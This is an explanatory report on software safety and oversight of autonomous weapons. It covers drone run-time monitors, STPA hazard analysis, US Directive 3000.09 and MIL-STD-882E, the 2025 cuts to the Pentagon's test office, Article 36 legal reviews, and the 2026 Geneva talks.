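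An interlock can check only simple facts, such as whether a wheel is on the ground or a key is in its lock. A run-time monitor can check more. It is a small program that watches a large one and takes over if the large one is about to break a rule. Brookings' *Pentagon Looks to Fix “Pervasive Vulnerability” in Drones* describes a monitor planned for HACMS that would take control of a drone only if it began to fly strangely. Fisher and colleagues report that by the end of the programme, the helicopter had a verified monitor that kept it inside a set area even when someone had loaded malicious software on board.

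Suppose an armed drone must not cross a border. Millions of lines of code, including a learned model, control where it flies. A monitor with a few hundred lines of code and its own position sensor checks once a second whether the drone still has room to turn back.

The drone flies at 50 metres per second. In a turn with its wings tilted by 30 degrees, its turning radius is *v*²/(*g* tan 30°), or 441 metres. It can fly 50 metres between two checks and another 50 before the turn begins, and its measured position may be off by 20 metres. The total is 561 metres, so the engineers make the monitor take over 600 metres from the border. The monitor then turns the drone away, regardless of why the main program was steering it toward the border. The monitor can also cut power to the launcher.

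Adding a separate monitor to keep a drone from crossing a border makes testing much easier. Suppose the main program heads for the border once in 1,000 hours and the monitor fails once in 10,000 such approaches. If the failures are independent, the drone crosses the border once in 10 million hours. Confirming that rate by flying the complete system would take about 30 million hours. Testing the two parts separately would take about 3,000 hours of flight and 30,000 simulated approaches. This advantage disappears if both parts use the same satellite receiver, because one false position would cause both to fail.

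The monitor's specification can also be wrong. If its designers forget about wind, a 20-metre-per-second wind towards the border could carry the drone about 300 metres across it, even if the monitor's code has been proved to meet its specification. Crews can bypass a monitor, as both Watchkeeper crews did with the master override. A border monitor also cannot recognise a wrong target on the permitted side.

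### Starting from the dangerous action

Engineers traditionally look for hazards by listing a system's parts and asking what would happen if each one broke. That approach would have missed the cause of the Watchkeeper crash at Boscombe Down, where the altimeters and the computer worked as their makers intended. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* describes STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a method she developed that starts from dangerous actions instead.

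Analysts first name the harm they want to prevent, such as an attack on the wrong people. They then draw a diagram of who controls what. On an armed drone, the operator sends an approval to the drone's computer, which commands the launcher, while sensors and a screen carry information back to the operator. For each command, the analysts ask how it could be dangerous:

- The computer gives the command when it should not.
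- It doesn't give the command when it should.
- It gives the command too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The command stops too soon or continues too long.

Analysts start with an unsafe action, such as "fires without valid permission". They then work backwards to identify the ways it could happen, including those in which nothing breaks, and write a requirement to prevent each one.

| How the drone could fire without valid permission | New requirement |
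|---|---|
| Its clock restarts, and an old approval looks new | Erase all approvals at every restart |
| The operator approves track 12, and the computer then gives that number to another aircraft | Tie each approval to one object, and cancel it if the number changes |
| The operator changes their mind, but the radio link is down | Make approvals expire by themselves |
| An officer says "ready" to mean "prepare", and the computer treats a ready launcher as free to fire | Require a separate command to fire |
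| The operator approves one object while the screen highlights another | Show the chosen object's position and height, and ask for confirmation |

The second row resembles the change of track numbers on the Vincennes, and the fourth describes how a Patriot destroyed an F/A-18 in 2003. These causes are easier to find once the accidents are known, so evidence from systems that had not yet failed is more useful.

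In 2006 Pereira, Lee and Howard described using the method to look for ways the US ballistic missile defence system could launch an interceptor by accident. According to Leveson, they found so many that officials delayed deployment and field testing by six months, and in many of them every component worked as intended. Leveson has an interest in the method's success. Nobody knows how many of those launches would have happened, but it was much better to find the problems on paper than in service.

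STPA depends on the analysts' knowledge and imagination, and it can't show that the list is complete. It also produces requirements rather than code, so a programmer can still implement one wrongly. Proof can help catch that mistake by checking the code against the requirement.

### What gets past all four

The table sets the four approaches against the five origins of failure from the start of this subject.

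| Origin | Proof | Several versions | Interlocks and monitors | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong code | Catches it where the specification covers it | Catch it unless the teams make the same mistake | Stop it if it would break a set limit | Rarely catches it directly |
| Wrong specification | Misses it | Miss it, since all versions share it | Stop it if the limit itself is sound | Its main strength |
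| Wrong settings or data | Can show that the program rejects impossible values | Miss it if all versions read the same data | Stop it only outside the limits | Can show where a check is missing |
| Misleading display | Mostly misses it | Mostly miss it | Can block some of the orders that result | Can catch it |
| Learned model on unfamiliar input | Misses most of it, since nobody can write a formula for what a bird in fog looks like | Help a little, if the models learned from different examples | Stop it only outside the limits | Can show where the weapon relies too much on the model |

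Wrong data is the hardest of the five to stop when it looks plausible. Suppose someone enters the coordinates of a hospital instead of a depot two streets away. A program proved correct will guide the drone to the hospital, three separate programs will compute the same route, and the monitor won't intervene because the hospital is inside the permitted area. STPA might lead the designers to require a check by a second person or a comparison with a list of protected sites. But the check will fail if both people use the same faulty document, and the comparison will fail if the hospital opened after the list was last updated.

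## What do governments require of these weapons, and is it enforced?

Monitors, proofs and hazard analyses take time and money, so contractors are more likely to use them if a government requires them and checks the work. Some of the most detailed public rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive binds the whole department, including the armed services, but it isn't a law, and the department can rewrite it.

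The 2023 version of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons was still the latest in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress. In June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise it, as Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The 2023 version applies until a new one takes effect.

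### "Acceptable levels" of failure

The directive is meant to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. Its glossary defines minimising as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", without giving a number. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, points out in *NOTEWORTHY*, his commentary on the revision, that this definition is new. The 2012 version required testing to "ensure" that a weapon works as intended, but testing now only has to provide "sufficient confidence".

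The softer wording is more realistic, since even 3 million hours without a failure would not prove that a weapon is safe. But without a number, officials can decide case by case how much confidence is enough. The directive requires one of these officials to oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but sets none itself.

Other requirements are similarly open.

| Subject | What the directive requires | What it leaves open |
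|---|---|---|
| Testing | Realistic trials against an enemy who adapts, and analysis of unexpected behaviour | The number of hours or trials |
| Time and area | The weapon completes its attacks within limits that match the commander's intentions, and otherwise stops or asks an operator | How long and how large |
| Updates | New tests to confirm that critical safety features still work | How much of the weapon to test again |
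| Repairs | A demonstration, before the weapon enters service, that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour | How fast, and how soon a correction must reach the whole fleet |
| Displays | Controls that trained operators readily understand, with clear information on the system's status | How to measure understanding |

The limit on area is new. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon can no longer field autonomous weapons that have no limits on time and area. But since the limits only have to match the commander's intentions, a time limit of either 30 minutes or 30 days could comply.

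The 2012 version prohibited a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle from choosing its own targets after losing contact with its operator. The 2023 version has no separate rule for lost communications. A drone designed to choose targets after losing contact has an autonomous mode, so it normally needs approval from senior officials. If they approve it, the drone may attack while out of contact, but it must stop if it can't stay within the time and area set for it, because it can't ask an operator whether to continue.

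The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human in the loop. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), a person can meet the requirement by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously.

### Weapons that skip the senior review

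Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before it enters service. Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they target objects rather than people
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, again only against objects
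- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical means against equipment, such as jamming

Aircraft count as objects even when people are inside, so the second exemption covers the ordinary defensive work of Patriot and Aegis, the systems involved in the shootdowns of 1988, 2003 and 2024. Exempt weapons must still meet the testing requirements. One reason to treat air defence differently is that a crew may have only seconds to respond to a missile. But the review concentrates on new kinds of weapon, even though the known accidents involved familiar ones.

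Scharre notes that the revision also widened the exemptions. Under the old text, an exempt defensive weapon had to be in the same place as people who could shut it down by hand. Now the supervisor can be elsewhere and rely on a network, which may be what fails.

The deputy defence secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. Any one of three officials can now request a waiver, which under the old text they had to do together.

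The directive doesn't apply to mines, unarmed vehicles or software that isn't part of a weapon. It wouldn't cover an American equivalent of the unarmed Watchkeeper drone, or the NORAD computers that reported false missile attacks.

### How much control the software has

For safety engineering, the directive refers developers to MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's general system-safety standard from 2012. With hardware, engineers usually rank a hazard by its severity and probability. Past data can't supply the probability that a particular software function will fail, so the standard has engineers classify each function by how much control it has over the hazard instead. They combine this with the severity to get an index from 1 to 5, which determines how thoroughly they must examine the software. The table gives the results for hazards that could kill someone.

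| Control category | What the software does | Index | Work required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, with no planned way to detect a fault and step in | 1 | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls it, but leaves time for an independent safety mechanism to act | 1 | The same |
| 3. Redundant and fault-tolerant | Issues a command that a person or another system must complete, with independent backups | 2 | The same, except for analysis of the code |
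| 4. Influential | Supplies safety information, but no accident follows if the operator does nothing | 3 | Analyse requirements and architecture, and run in-depth safety tests |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no role in the hazard | 5 | None |

If a drone has no radio link and no monitor, the function that commands its launcher to fire at an object the drone has selected belongs in category 1, and engineers must analyse the function's code. Adding an independent timer that cuts power to the launcher may move the function to category 2, but the index stays the same, so engineers must still analyse the code. If an operator must also complete each command to fire, and there are independent backups, the function moves to category 3 and the standard no longer requires that analysis.

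That reduction makes sense if the operator actually checks what the screen shows. An operator who has learned to accept it without question adds much less protection than the category implies.

The standard also has no separate severity level for mass harm. Its highest level, "catastrophic", starts at a single death. A defect that could kill one technician can therefore receive the same index, and require the same minimum amount of work, as a defect shared by 10,000 armed drones.

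### The test office after May 2025

DOT&E, the Pentagon office whose F-35 findings appear earlier, checks operational tests independently of the armed services. Congress created it in 1983 after weapons such as the M16 rifle failed, according to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, by the watchdog group POGO. Under the directive, DOT&E evaluates whether autonomous weapons have met the testing standards, but only for programmes it oversees.

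On 28 May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the Pentagon's testing-oversight office. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) reports a cut from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members. Military Times (2026), drawing on a GAO report, describes a cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, and adds that contractor support was to end within seven days. The starting figures probably differ because some authorised posts were vacant. CBS News reported that the office was evaluating more than 230 weapon systems at the time.

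*Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that Hegseth argued the office's redundant functions slowed the deployment of good weapons, and that he expected the cuts to save $300 million a year. Former officials told Defense One that the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions but might not reduce safety, since the services would still do their own testing.

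In 2026, GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes GAO's concern that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls".

POGO counts 99 programmes removed from the office's oversight list, including the Army's new rifle, and attributes the removals to the staff cuts. GAO found that several factors contributed, so the cuts may not explain all 99.

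These findings concern oversight, and nobody has published evidence that the cuts caused a failure in service. Such evidence would be hard to find so soon, because any missed defects would probably be rare and a smaller office writes fewer of the reports that might reveal them. The office may shrink further, as Liang reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds.

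### Is faster software safer?

The cuts coincided with a campaign to buy weapons and software faster. In March 2025 Hegseth made the Pentagon's software pathway the preferred route for buying software, including for weapons. Programmes on this pathway work closely with users and deliver new capabilities at least once a year. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" that took effect on 8 September 2026. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November memo meant to shorten approvals for weapons that shoot down drones.

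The White House presents faster adoption of AI as compatible with safety. Its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on Trump's June memorandum calls for faster adoption and also promises that the systems will be "robust, steerable, controllable".

Past accidents support part of this case. Faster delivery might have brought the corrected Patriot software to Dhahran in time, and earlier feedback from users might have improved the display on the Vincennes.

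But each release also replaces software that people have used for a long time with new software. Suppose 1,000 armed drones each fly three hours a day, about 1.1 million hours a year in total.

| | New software every year | New software every month |
|---|---|---|
| Hours that each version flies | 1.1 million | 91,000 |
| Failure rate that those hours can rule out, if nothing goes wrong | One in 365,000 hours | One in 30,000 hours |
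| Average wait for a correction in the next release | Six months | Two weeks |
| Wrong attacks during that wait, if a known defect causes one every 100,000 hours | 5 or 6 | About 0.5 |

Monthly releases limit the harm from known defects, but they provide only a twelfth as much evidence about undiscovered ones as annual releases do, because each version is used for a twelfth as long. The difference is smaller in practice. An armed force with annual releases can send an emergency correction or ground the fleet, and hours of use before a small update still provide some evidence about the new version. Developers could also update most of the software often and rarely change the small program that controls firing, provided that partitions isolate it from the rest.

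Developing weapons quickly is riskier when it also removes the independent check. The "middle tier" is a fast route for developing and fielding new weapons. Military Times reports that it had about 110 programmes in February 2026, and that DOT&E's oversight list included only 15 of them. The office's staff warned that the services could use fast routes to avoid tests that the law requires. The services check their own work on the other 95 or so programmes, though any that involve autonomous weapons must still follow the testing rules in Directive 3000.09, which apply to every route.

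### Legal reviews

More than 170 countries have joined Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions. Article 36 of the protocol requires a country that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined, but its own rules require a legal review. *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (Hall, 2017) describes that review and a separate safety review for any munition that the US services might use in joint operations.

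Legal reviews are poorly suited to catching software defects. Lawyers consider how a weapon is likely to behave in its normal or expected use. A drone that can't reliably distinguish soldiers from civilians might fail, because the law forbids weapons that nobody can direct at a military target. But a drone that distinguishes them correctly except after a clock restart would probably pass, because neither the lawyers nor the engineers would know about the defect. Article 36 also doesn't specify when updated software becomes a new weapon. The Pentagon's directive is clearer and requires legal reviews of modifications.

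Nor does the article create an inspector. Each country reviews its own weapons and has no duty to publish the result.

Britain is a party to the protocol and has military lawyers conduct these reviews, but does not publish the conclusions. In a 2022 policy, its defence ministry called it unacceptable for weapons to identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". People can exercise this control by setting the weapon's limits beforehand, so they need not watch each attack. The ministry's 2024 internal rules on dependable AI also make named senior officers responsible for the technology. Like the American directive, the policy and the rules are internal orders, not laws. Britain has been unusually open about some accidents, as with its inquiry into the Watchkeeper crash.

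### What Geneva decided

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. Its review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, mainly because the United States and Russia objected, as Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports.

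The 128 member countries gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. The countries will then decide whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries that supported or were open to negotiating a binding text. The Swiss hosts called the compromise a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

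Earlier texts from the talks address accidents but do not bind anyone to specific measures. In 2019 the members endorsed principles that call for assessing and mitigating risks throughout design and testing. The experts' 2023 report recommends limiting a weapon's targets, duration, area and scale of operation where the law requires it. Drafts from 2024 and 2025 also list self-destruct and self-deactivation mechanisms, similar to those in the convention's rules on scattered landmines. Unlike the landmine rules, the drafts set no failure rate that a manufacturer could test against.

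Castellanos-Jankiewicz sees a larger gap in the experts' 2026 report, which covers human control before and during a weapon's use, but once jamming cuts the link to the operator, only the decisions made before launch matter. International criminal law generally requires intent, so a commander is unlikely to face prosecution if a drone unforeseeably kills civilians while nobody can observe it. Others argue that whoever deploys the weapon remains responsible under existing law. For a software accident, the first view is more convincing on criminal guilt, because nobody intended the deaths. A country can owe compensation for what its forces do even if no individual committed a crime.

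### What outsiders can check

Some of these rules are legal duties, while others are promises that a government can drop.

| Rule | Force | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 reviews | Binding treaty duty for members | The duty, but seldom a review |
| US laws on reporting to Congress | Binding on the defence secretary | The duty to report; the reports go to congressional committees |
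| Directive 3000.09 and Britain's internal rules | Binding inside each ministry, which can change them | The rules, but few decisions made under them |
| The 2023 political declaration on military AI, endorsed by 58 countries | Promise | The text and the list of countries |
| The planned Geneva instrument | Undecided | Drafts and public statements |

The political declaration, which the United States started, asks governments to test military AI rigorously and to be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways, but it has no means of enforcement.

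The American reporting laws are newer and more demanding. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defence secretary must tell congressional committees about any change to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days and notify Congress of waivers. The secretary must also report every year until 2029 on which lethal autonomous weapons the United States has approved and deployed. This gives legislators a way to check on these weapons, but senior defence officials have not publicly confirmed whether the country has developed any.

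Human Rights Watch cites a 2019 finding that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review, seven years after the Pentagon created it. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, an official declined to comment on individual weapons. Outsiders can't tell whether every weapon up to then had been exempt, some reviews were secret, or officials ignored the rule.

A draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026 would write the review process into law. It would also require fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, records of how each weapon selected its targets, and central data collection on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Liang considers the bill's path through Congress uncertain, and the House committee's version is less specific. The data collection could be the most useful part of the Senate bill for preventing accidents, because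 near misses are far more common than shootdowns.
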